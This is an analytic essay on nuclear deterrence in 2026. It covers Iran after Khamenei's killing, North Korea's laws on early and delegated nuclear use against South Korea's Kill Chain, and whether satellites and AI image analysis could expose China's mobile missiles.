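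Khamenei's most effective precaution that day would have been to meet his advisers in the tunnels and bunkers beneath the compound. They met above ground, even though Israel had killed many of Iran's generals in a surprise attack eight months earlier and the United States had just completed its largest military build-up in the region in two decades. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they could not explain why. The talks in Geneva may have reassured Khamenei and his advisers, or they may have thought daylight safer, but these are guesses.

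There is no good evidence that Iran was preparing to strike first in February, even though it had more reason to fear an attack than the Soviet Union had in 1983. Iran's missiles could hurt Israel and American bases but could not disarm Israel or the United States, so attacking first would have brought on the war without making Iran much safer.

But Iran's ability to retaliate survived the loss of its leaders. Iran fired on Israel and on Gulf states that host American forces, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. During the ceasefire in April, RUSI cited reports of an American assessment that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile launchers and was reopening bombed sites. Israel and the United States had controlled the air for weeks by then, but they had been much better at finding leaders than at finding launchers, or at least than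 at keeping the launchers they hit out of action.

### After Khamenei

The CIA's forecast of a hardline successor proved more accurate than the hope of an uprising. In early March the Assembly chose Mojtaba Khamenei, whom many considered even more hostile to the United States than his father. After a month of bombing, senior Israeli officials described Iran's government as battered but stable and said it felt triumphant at having survived.

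Iran's new supreme leader has protected himself by staying out of sight, which has done him some political harm. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, report that he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July and did not even send a written message. A group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making decisions since the war began, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). In August, former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures told Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, that the Revolutionary Guards might now dominate the most important decisions. Killing one man may be less useful against a government run by a group, and it is harder to know whose promise would count in a negotiation.

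The war has not fully ended. Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and signed a preliminary agreement in June. By then at least 7,000 people had died, most of them in Iran and Lebanon, according to The Business Times' *US, Iran envoys head for talks, Israeli strikes continue after ceasefire* (2026). Israel and Iran exchanged heavy fire in June, and the United States bombed Iran again on 8 July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026).

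By early December the talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging occasional strikes. The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports and had turned back or diverted 163 commercial ships, according to US military figures in CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Iran still claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December, at least five of them attacks.

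## The Korean peninsula: a weaker state that promises to fire early

Iran could not respond to the killing of its leader with nuclear weapons, but North Korea could, and it has written into law that it will. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 North Korean weapons in July 2026, with enough new material for 7 to 18 more each year. But South Korea and the United States have much stronger conventional forces and can see far more of the North than it can see of them. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has responded by threatening to use nuclear weapons before an expected attack lands, and to have them used even if he is dead.

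### What each side can see

South Korea long depended on the United States for most of its intelligence about the North. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) argues that South Korea began building its own sensors and strike forces partly in case the United States abandoned it. It has since bought four American Global Hawk surveillance drones, and in November 2025 it launched the last of five large spy satellites. One satellite takes optical and infrared images, and the other four use radar, which works at night and through cloud.

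The defence ministry expects the five satellites together to check on the North every two hours, according to Kabar's *S. Korea's 5th spy satellite successfully put into orbit* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Military Reconnaissance Satellite No. 3 to Launch Within the Year* makes clear that this figure refers to specific targets, not the whole country. Majumdar's *South Korea launches fifth reconnaissance satellite* reports that Hanwha Systems, which makes the radars, cites four to six observations a day. If Hanwha means each satellite, this fits the ministry's claim. If it means all four radar satellites together, the usual gap between observations is four to six hours.

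South Korea is trying to shorten the gaps. In October 2026 it launched five small satellites whose cameras can pick out objects a metre across, according to Anadolu Agency's *South Korea launches homegrown Nuri rocket carrying 15 satellites*, and the military wants 50 to 60 small satellites by 2030.

North Korea put its first spy satellite into orbit in November 2023 and promised three more for 2024. The rocket carrying the next one exploded in May 2024, and the North had not launched another by November 2025. It can learn a good deal about the South, an open society, from news reports and agents, but it won't learn from them where the South's stealth aircraft are on a given night.

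South Korea has published little about how it uses AI for warning or targeting. Bowers and Hiim found that planners wanted new data-processing technology to run their strike plans without American help, but this doesn't show that software is already finding targets. Kim told his party's congress in 2026 to apply AI and space technology to defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026).

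### Kill Chain and the plan to attack the leadership

In 2012 South Korea announced Kill Chain, a plan to detect when North Korea is about to launch missiles and destroy them first with conventional weapons. A missile-defence system was meant to intercept any that survived. After the North's fifth nuclear test, in September 2016, the South added Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to attack the North's leaders and military headquarters.

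On paper, South Korea would carry out Kill Chain before a North Korean attack and the leadership plan only after one. Kim would be unwise to rely on this distinction, because the same missiles could serve both plans. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, also describes Kill Chain itself as targeting the North's command system. President Moon Jae-in's government dropped the names of both plans in 2018 while seeking talks with Kim, but planned five-year spending on the forces behind them and on missile defence rose from about $7 billion for 2016–20 to about $28 billion for 2020–24.

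Kill Chain leaves very little time for each step:

| Step | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between satellite checks on one target | 2 hours | Kabar |
| South Korea's original allowance from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher | 30 minutes | Bowers and Hiim |
| North Korean preparation for a launch, according to an American general in 2018 | About 12 minutes | Bowers and Hiim |
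| Flight of a missile fired from 500 km away | About 6 minutes | Bowers and Hiim |

If satellites pass every two hours and a launcher needs 12 minutes in the open, a satellite will be overhead during the preparations only about one time in ten. Drones and American sensors fill some of the gap, but satellite orbits are predictable, so crews can time their movements to avoid them. South Korea is therefore much more likely to notice that launchers have left their bases than to see one getting ready to fire.

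South Korea would also have to hit many launchers. South Korean lawmakers suggested in 2016 that the North might have 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, and the North has built thousands of underground shelters. Since the South could not tell which missiles carried nuclear warheads, it would probably have to attack them all. Bowers and Hiim estimated that the South's F-15K jets could fire 86 cruise missiles in a first strike. South Korea has many more missiles on land and at sea, but it reportedly aimed to use its whole missile force to destroy 70% of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. By then, the North could have fired the rest.

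Suppose the South had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and each success was independent. Its chance of destroying all 200 would be about 13%. In August 2024 North Korea displayed another 250 nuclear-capable launchers. With those included, the chance of destroying all 450 would be about 1%.

Bowers and Hiim (2024), in *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula*, think South Korea might once have had some chance of disarming the North, when the North had only a few liquid-fueled missiles that took a long time to prepare. They now consider a disarming strike with conventional weapons almost impossible. South Korea did not attack during the period when a strike might have worked. One likely reason is that the North could have responded by shelling Seoul, which is within range of its massed artillery.

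### North Korea's answer

North Korea has made its missiles harder to detect before launch. Crews can store solid-fuel missiles ready to fire, so they don't have to spend time fuelling them in the open. The North also fired missiles from a train in 2021 and from under a reservoir in 2022, so the South has more kinds of places to watch.

In September 2022 it adopted a law on when it would use these weapons. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions:

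- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has happened or is imminent;
- an attack of any kind on the leadership or the nuclear command has happened or is imminent;
- a lethal attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent;
- nuclear use is unavoidable to stop a war from expanding or to seize the initiative;
- a catastrophic crisis threatens the state or its people.

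A 2013 law described nuclear weapons as a way to deter or answer an attack by a nuclear state. Under the 2022 law, Kim could order a nuclear strike if he expected a conventional raid on his headquarters. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, argues in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the law's last condition for nuclear use might also cover a political or economic crisis at home. He also points out that the law requires nuclear forces to be ready to launch at any time, a higher state of alert than most countries with small or medium arsenals maintain.

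Under North Korean law, Kim alone decides on nuclear use, with one exception. If an attack puts his command and control in danger, the law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Officers could carry out such a plan, so the launch need not be automated. But "in danger" is a much looser condition than Kim's confirmed death.

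The law and its timing suggest it was partly a reply to Seoul. Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. The allies had also simulated, in joint exercises, attacks on the North's leadership.

### Changes since the killing of Khamenei

North Korea amended its constitution on 23 March 2026, just over three weeks after Khamenei's death. Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. South Korea released the text in May, and the North published it in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*).

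38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges that Article 89 probably puts an existing plan into the constitution. It adds that the text probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so the clause on delegation may be older than the attack on Tehran. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* describes a revised rule on automatic retaliation, but the wording it quotes is almost identical to that of the 2022 law. In the same article, Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, calls Iran "the wake-up call". The killing may have made Kim keener to advertise the plan, but he had evidently worried about such a strike for years.

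The Institute for the Study of War interprets Article 89 partly as a response to Kill Chain and the leadership plan, because an enemy that could stop all launches by killing one man would have a strong reason to try. It adds that launchers hidden in remote areas may lose contact with Pyongyang. If only Kim can authorise a launch, crews who cannot reach him cannot retaliate. Dispersing its missiles more widely therefore gives North Korea more reason to let other people fire them. It is unclear whether Kim, who has built his rule on personal control, would give others that authority.

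### How a false alarm could lead to war

Suppose a naval clash kills sailors on both sides. Kim doesn't want a war, but he fears the South will use the clash as an excuse to attack, so he orders his launchers out of their bases. Two hours later, South Korean analysts see in a satellite image that the garages are empty.

The empty garages should not alarm the South much. Suppose its officials had put the chance that Kim was about to attack at 5% before the satellite pass. Suppose also that he is 90% likely to disperse his launchers if he is planning an attack, and 60% likely if he is only frightened, because he knows how closely the South is watching. The dispersal should then raise their estimate only to about 7%. The South's surveillance has made the North afraid to leave its missiles in their garages, so their departure is a poor warning sign. But officials who have spent billions on detecting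 this movement may find it hard to treat it as unimportant.

The South now loads cruise missiles onto its jets and sends ships to sea. It has good defensive reasons, since aircraft on the ground are easy targets and Kill Chain needs forces ready at very short notice. But North Korea sees only some of these preparations, and the South would make the same ones before trying to kill Kim. Kim goes underground and stops using his phones because, as Bowers and Hiim note, any communication might reveal where he is. He may also delegate authority to fire. To the South, his silence looks like another sign that he is preparing for war. It also makes him harder to reach with an assurance that no attack is coming.

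North Korea could mistake a malfunction for an attack. A radar might show aircraft that aren't there, or a commander might lose contact with Pyongyang because of an ordinary power cut. If the commander has authority to fire when the leadership is in danger, he has only minutes to decide whether it is. South Korean leaders might also attack first, because they know he may be about to fire.

Even a limited South Korean strike could start a full war. An attack on hundreds of military sites would look much the same to Kim whether the South meant to destroy only his nuclear weapons or to topple his government as well. Bowers and Hiim suggest that he might then fire at South Korea but hold back his longer-range missiles to try to deter American retaliation.

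This scenario requires several mistakes in a row, and either government could stop it by waiting. The allies have practised attacks on the North's leadership without setting off a war, which suggests Kim is more cautious than his law requires. But he has less reason to panic over a peacetime exercise than over similar activity after a deadly clash.

### Does the threat deter, or does it add to the danger?

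North Korea would almost certainly lose a long war, so it has to make its enemies doubt that they could win quickly. A vague threat can help create that doubt. Chad O'Carroll, who founded the news site NK News, thought the 2022 law was meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a much wider range of actions. Delegating launch authority also guards against the loss of Kim, which building more launchers cannot do. If only he could order a launch, killing him would disarm the country even if every launcher survived.

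But it is hard to show that the law has prevented anything. The allies did not attack before 2022 either, and the North's growing number of launchers would discourage them even without the law. Kim also makes threats that he is unlikely to carry out. According to Aleshin (2026), writing for the Russian outlet Vesti, Kim declared in November 2026 that he would treat any denial of the North's nuclear status as a declaration of war. Taken literally, this would cover the denuclearisation policy that Seoul and Washington reaffirmed in 2022.

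Some South Korean officers argue in War on the Rocks that the South's conventional forces make war less likely by lowering the North's expectations of what it could gain from nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that North Korea was "likely to remain deterred", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*. Bowers and Hiim accept that the South's missiles are very useful in a conventional war and could limit the damage in a nuclear one, but they object to using the missiles to threaten the North's nuclear forces and leaders. A threat of massive retaliation works only on a leader who expects to survive if he holds back, and the South's plan to target the North's leaders gives Kim reason to doubt that he would.

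The promise to retaliate if Kim is killed probably deters attempts on his life, and it would be fairly safe if officers had to confirm his death before firing. The promise to fire when an attack merely seems imminent is harder to defend. It adds little deterrence, because enough launchers would survive a conventional strike for the North to retaliate anyway, and it requires a poorly informed government to guess what a better-informed one is about to do. The North's vulnerability to attack already makes it readier to strike first, and the promise to fire early also encourages its commanders to act on suspicion.

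South Korea could reduce the danger without giving up its missiles, for example by no longer threatening Kim personally. President Lee Jae-myung has taken smaller steps, such as removing propaganda loudspeakers from the border and proposing to restore a no-fly zone there. In May 2026 Kim ordered more long-range artillery for the border.

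## American sensors and China's nuclear forces

China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, whereas North Korea threatens to use them early. China's weapons can therefore deter the United States only if some would survive an American attack. For their survival, China has relied mainly on missiles that trucks carry between hiding places. American satellites, and the software that sorts their pictures, are making these trucks easier to find. Meanwhile, China has been building hundreds of new missile silos. Experts disagree about whether the United States could ever find enough of the trucks to risk a first strike, and about how much China's fear of such a strike explains the new silos.

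### Finding a missile on a truck

In peacetime China keeps its mobile launchers in garrisons, which are easy to find, so an attacker who struck without warning would hardly need to search for them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) listed 45 Chinese missile brigades, about 30 of them with a known or probable nuclear role, and gave map coordinates for many of their bases. It also described a central storage complex for warheads, headquartered in Baoji.

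An attacker would have to start searching for China's mobile launchers once they left their bases. According to Kristensen (2009), a Chinese defence white paper described how the country would raise the alert level of its nuclear forces in stages as a crisis grew. Like Hersman and colleagues, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that signs of the launchers dispersing could tempt an attacker to strike at once, especially if it had no hope of following them afterwards.

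Satellite cameras are of limited use once the launchers are on the road, because the cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which together occur in about 30% of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in less than 1% of hours. An attacker looking for launchers across China would have the same problem.

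Radar avoids this problem, but radar satellites used to be expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 of them that would have cost at least $33 billion to design and build. It could have watched a given place only 20 to 40% of the time at a resolution of one metre. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 to 10 million.

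The small satellites are less of a bargain than their unit price suggests. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large satellites would have, so matching the coverage of one large satellite takes about a hundred small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total. But a hundred satellites pass overhead much more often than one does, and searching for moving trucks requires frequent passes. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could persistently watch the Earth's surface.

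Machine learning helps most with sorting these images. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries many pictures they can use to train software to recognise them.

Even very accurate software would raise many false alarms, because China has so many other trucks and buses. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker could rule out some of these by checking whether radio signals came from the same place. China could respond by keeping its crews off the radio, or by setting up hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. It could also disguise the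 launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary goods truck.

Such software failed badly in a US Air Force test in 2021. The experimental program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant, then tested on data from one that looked at several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but China does not have to show its wartime disguises in peacetime, so even a much better program might have no examples to learn from.

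The attacker must then keep each launcher in view until a warhead arrives. Crews can park under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, and move in short bursts when few satellites are overhead. They can jam radars, and in a war China could shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage. Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that several cheap countermeasures work against radar in space. His later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), argues that analysts underestimate mobile missiles because they assume crews will operate them badly.

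Tunnels protect launchers from sensors better than netting does, but they have entrances. CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can block access to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons. An attacker who knows where the entrances are may be able to trap a launcher without seeing it.

The last step is to strike the launchers, which American ballistic missiles would take 20 to 40 minutes to reach. Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that knowing where a launcher was at one moment is not enough. A truck driving at 40 km/h can be 20 km away in half an hour. The United States has chosen not to let its nuclear missiles receive new target positions in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. It could instead strike every place the truck might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up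 to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would require 3,600 warheads, more than twice the 1,550 that the New START treaty let the United States deploy.

Faster analysis could reduce that number. If analysts need half an hour to confirm a sighting and the missile flies for another half hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 km of the sighting. If software makes the confirmation almost instant, the radius falls to 20 km, which cuts the area by three-quarters.

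In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin doubted that a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles if their crews took simple precautions. But he did not think the missiles would necessarily survive, because the American arsenal was so large. His assessment still holds up fairly well.

### Finding a submarine

The search for a submarine also starts at its base and becomes much harder once the submarine leaves. China has six Type 094 missile submarines and keeps one on patrol at all times. CSIS describes them as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones. To reach the open Pacific, they must also pass through narrow waters such as the Luzon Strait, where an enemy could place sensors.

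Physical limits make submarines hard to detect in the open ocean. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion fades with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only 10 times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that such a sensor would extend the detection range for a quiet submarine from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. Radar satellites might detect the surface waves above a fast, shallow submarine, but only if their operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

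American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. If a new sensor had a range of 5 km, scanning that area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air or 100,000 underwater. AI could combine the faint signals the drones pick up with other data, but the search would still need the drones.

Chinese submarines have far less room to move if they stay near home, though Chinese ships and aircraft can protect them there. CSIS expects American and allied forces to confine them to those waters in a crisis. Even their new JL-3 missile could not reach most of the American homeland from there, so the submarines might survive an attack and still be unable to threaten most American cities.

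### What an American strike might leave

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modeled how much of China's nuclear force would have survived a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases he found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured". Nobody attacked, and he concludes that China has needed very little to feel that its deterrent works. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu called this approach "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China tries to make sure an attacker can never be confident of destroying its whole nuclear force.

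CSIS has used Wu's model to calculate the effect of an American strike on China's nuclear force in 2025 and on a larger one in 2035. In the model, China sends its mobile missiles to underground sites in a crisis, and American sensors have several chances to detect them. CSIS took the detection odds from Wu's study. For 2035, it assumed that every brigade now deployed or in development has all its launchers, and that half the intercontinental missiles carry warheads in peacetime.

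| Part of the force | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | None expected to survive | No more than 2 or 3 survive |
| Mobile missiles, peacetime | Very few survive | Very few survive unless China changes how it disperses them |
| Mobile missiles, high alert | Many more survive, but not a reassuring number | At most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The figure of 22 launchers rests on the assumptions that American surveillance keeps improving and that Chinese planners are pessimistic about their own warheads. It also depends on detection odds that only a few governments can check. The calculation therefore shows what would follow if American sensors worked about as well as Wu assumes, but not whether AI will make them work that well. The results for silos are firmer because silos can't move.

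CSIS puts the yield of each surviving warhead at 425 kilotons. Thirty would total almost 13 megatons, far more than the few megatons that worried Kaysen in 1961. Supporters of better missile defences hope to stop attacks of about this size. But if a defence had a 90% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it would stop all 30 only about 4% of the time, and on average three would get through.

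CSIS gives other reasons why trying to exploit its advantage would be dangerous for the United States. If the United States kept half its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia, an attack on China would use too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could help, but they can't reach the silo fields deep inside China, and a war might already have used up most of them. American aircraft also couldn't count on circling over China until a launcher appeared, as Israeli aircraft did over Iran.

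### Why destroying 95% is not enough

If China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, five would survive on average. Assuming the outcomes are independent, as in the similar calculation for North Korea, the chance that none would survive is about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
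|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Destroying even 95% of the launchers is very hard, because an attack has to get every step right. If the attacker detects 99% of the launchers, correctly identifies 99% of those, tracks 98% of those until impact and destroys 99% of the ones it tracks, it destroys 95% overall. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, it destroys only 66%, and 34 of every 100 launchers survive.

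In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one program would probably analyse most of the images and Chinese crews would all follow similar rules for hiding. A mistake about one launcher would therefore probably be repeated for many others.

Suppose that nine times out of ten the software works as its designers expect, and the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. The tenth time, a new kind of netting defeats the software and the chance falls to 59%. The average chance is still 95%, so five launchers survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 33%, and there is a one in ten chance that about 41 survive.

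Shared errors therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. The attacker can't know beforehand which it will get, since it can't rehearse against China's real forces, and a program like the Air Force's may show no sign of a problem. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The way the system had been tested would give the president little reason to trust it.

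### Whether AI will make retaliation impossible

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining both main ways to protect nuclear weapons. More accurate warheads can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find weapons that used to be hidden. The CSIS results for silos support the claim about accuracy. The claim about sensors is much more contested, because crews of mobile launchers can change their habits to avoid detection.

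Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, predicts in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that networks of sensors and AI analysis will expose mobile missiles, and perhaps submarines, within 20 to 25 years. She thinks the nuclear powers will keep up with one another in technology and so lose their hiding places at about the same time. This might be stable, although every country would have to keep its weapons on high alert. She worries more about the transition, when one country may be ahead.

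Her forecast matters for windows of opportunity because a state has no preventive motive if its rival is becoming just as exposed. But equally good sensors would still leave China more exposed. American submarines sail straight into the open ocean, while Chinese ones have to pass through straits that their enemies can watch. China also relies more on truck-mounted missiles, and the United States has no mobile missiles on land, so a breakthrough in finding trucks would harm China and have almost no effect on the United States.

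Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. An attacker would need to destroy China's silos, launchers, submarines and bombers at almost the same moment. It might instead try to stop China from sending the launch order, for instance with a cyberattack, but it could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. The defender can respond cheaply at every stage, with netting, decoys or faster trucks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a short window of vulnerability could open, as one may have when the US Navy could follow many Soviet submarines. They are less sure what would happen if AI advanced too fast for a rival to adapt. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could put deterrence at risk.

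The case against a first strike is very strong in peacetime, when the alternative is no war at all, but weaker in a war that already seems likely to turn nuclear. A president who expected 200 warheads to hit American cities might prefer to face 20, even though 20 would be a catastrophe. General Power reasoned this way in 1961 when he told Kennedy to strike first if nuclear war was inevitable. Partly for this reason, Glaser and Fetter (2016) treat limiting damage as fundamentally different from deterrence, and they examine whether the United States should try to keep its ability to limit damage in a nuclear war with China. An imperfect intelligence lead is thus unlikely to start a war between the two countries, but it could make one escalate.

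Horowitz is more concerned about the country whose forces are vulnerable. He argues that countries confident they can retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while insecure ones may accept less reliable systems in exchange for speed. They might, for instance, rely more on software to judge whether an attack is coming, and developers would have to train that software on simulations. He expects the danger to be greatest soon after a country adopts a new system, when its officers trust it more than they should.

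His examples of insecure states are North Korea and Pakistan, and he says there is too little evidence yet to test the theory. China is an awkward case for it. If Wu and CSIS are right, Chinese leaders have good reason to doubt that their forces would survive. Yet they lived with that doubt for decades without putting their missiles on hair-trigger alert, and in November 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

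### How China has responded

The most visible change is the new silos. CSIS expects China to add 350 silo launchers by the 2030s, including those in three fields for solid-fuel missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists 90 silos in one of these fields, near Yulin. Private analysts found the fields in commercial satellite pictures, so China can't expect to hide them from the United States. The silos may still help China, because an attacker would have to use warheads on each one. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) had warned that better tracking would lead countries to build more weapons in this way.

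China's silo-based missiles are most useful if they are launched before American warheads arrive. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2015 government white paper prioritised early warning and rapid response. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, went further and called for keeping land-based missiles on high alert. Both documents point towards launch on warning. CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit, and thinks the silos will add little to China's ability to retaliate until China has a better warning network and well-practised launch procedures.

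Launch on warning would make American intelligence on Chinese missiles much less useful, since China would have launched the missiles before American warheads landed. China would also depend more on its own sensors being right, as the Soviet Union did during the false alarm of September 1983. The textbook has very little on false warnings, although the Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts have been discussing safeguards.

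China has developed the longer-range JL-3 missile, which lets its submarines threaten more of the United States without leaving protected waters. Quieter submarines would do more for China's security than longer-range missiles, but they take longer to develop. CSIS suggests that China may be using large numbers of missiles to make up for weaknesses it can't fix quickly.

Some people in China think its forces are stronger than this. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (Liu, 2020), a former senior colonel says that two decades of work on land and at sea have ensured that China could retaliate after a first strike. A retired officer would probably say this in public whether or not he believed it, so his statement is weak evidence about the forces.

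A conventional war could also look like the start of a nuclear one. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy the missiles threatening their bases, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that Chinese leaders might mistake this for the beginning of a disarming strike. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2022) examined this kind of pressure to use weapons or lose them and judged the risk extremely low. His conclusion depends on both sides showing restraint in their planning and operations, which would be hard while they are trying to destroy each other's missiles.

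### How much of this is fear of American surveillance

Chinese strategists worry about their nuclear forces being disarmed. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) reports that recent Chinese texts describe precision conventional weapons, missile defences, and cyber and space weapons as capable of undermining a country's second-strike force. Surveillance is part of that threat because precision strikes require knowing where the targets are. Missile defences would be a concern even if the United States could not find any Chinese launchers.

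*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015) predicted that new American capabilities might press China to expand its forces or to replace its existing strategy with something like launch on warning. Six years later the silo fields came to light, and China has moved some way in both directions. A forecast made before the build-up was visible is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, although anyone who expected a richer China to want a bigger arsenal would also have predicted the growth.

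The silos fit the theory least well. A country that feared only American satellites would do better to spend on tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines. Missile defence explains the numbers more easily, since China needs more surviving missiles if the United States can shoot some of them down. Fetter and Sankaran think missile defence is probably also the main reason China and Russia are developing long-range hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for the interceptors that protect the American homeland.

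Other explanations concern China's aims. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) argues that the build-up is large enough to support a new strategy of limited first use, which could help China coerce a neighbour or keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, thinks China wants to protect its ability to retaliate so that the United States can't coerce it over Taiwan. The build-up is consistent with both explanations, because a force that could survive an American attack would protect China from threats and also let it make bolder threats of its own.

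If, as Wu suggests, China was content with an uncertain deterrent for decades, it is harder to explain why it changed its mind when it did. American sensors have improved, but relations between the two countries have also worsened greatly. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials increasingly insist on stabilising the political relationship before discussing nuclear weapons. Chinese experts quoted by Glaser and Fetter had a complaint that better tunnels would not resolve. They objected that the United States would not say whether it accepted "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could destroy the other whoever struck first.

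Fear of a disarming strike probably explains China's interest in early warning and higher alert, and some of the growth in its nuclear forces. American surveillance adds to that fear, but so do accurate warheads and missile defences, and only Chinese leaders know how much each one matters to them. If surveillance were the only cause, the United States could do little to reassure them, because it can't prove that it has stopped using satellites to look for missile trucks. It could do more to reassure them about missile defence. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that could protect American missile silos but not cities, which would make American forces safer without weakening China's ability to retaliate.

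## Chinese sensors and American forces near Taiwan

The United States does most of the surveillance in the contest over China's nuclear missiles, but around Taiwan China also watches American ships, air bases and missile batteries, and it has built hundreds of satellites to do so. If China invaded Taiwan and the United States came to the island's defence, China might want to hit these forces while it knew where they were, and American commanders might want to act before China found them. Both pressures would be strongest in the first days of a crisis, though they give neither government much reason to start a war it would otherwise avoid.

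### Who can see more

Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, who leads the US Space Force's combat command, said in February 2026 that China had about 1,900 satellites, up from fewer than 100 when Xi Jinping came to power. More than 500 were remote-sensing satellites, which observe the Earth from orbit. *China's Growing Armada Of Spy Satellites Is Pushing Space Force* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes him as saying that China designed these to track American ships and aircraft in the Pacific and to direct long-range weapons at them.

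Other official counts are lower. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* gives more than 1,060 satellites in December 2024, about 510 of them useful for ISR. A Pentagon report a year later put the total at 1,189 but the ISR figure still at just over 510, according to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). China put only 217 payloads into orbit in all of 2023, so it can't have added 700 satellites in the two months before Gagnon spoke. The totals must refer to different dates or count different things. The nearly unchanged ISR figure suggests that most of the recent growth is in other kinds, such as communications satellites.

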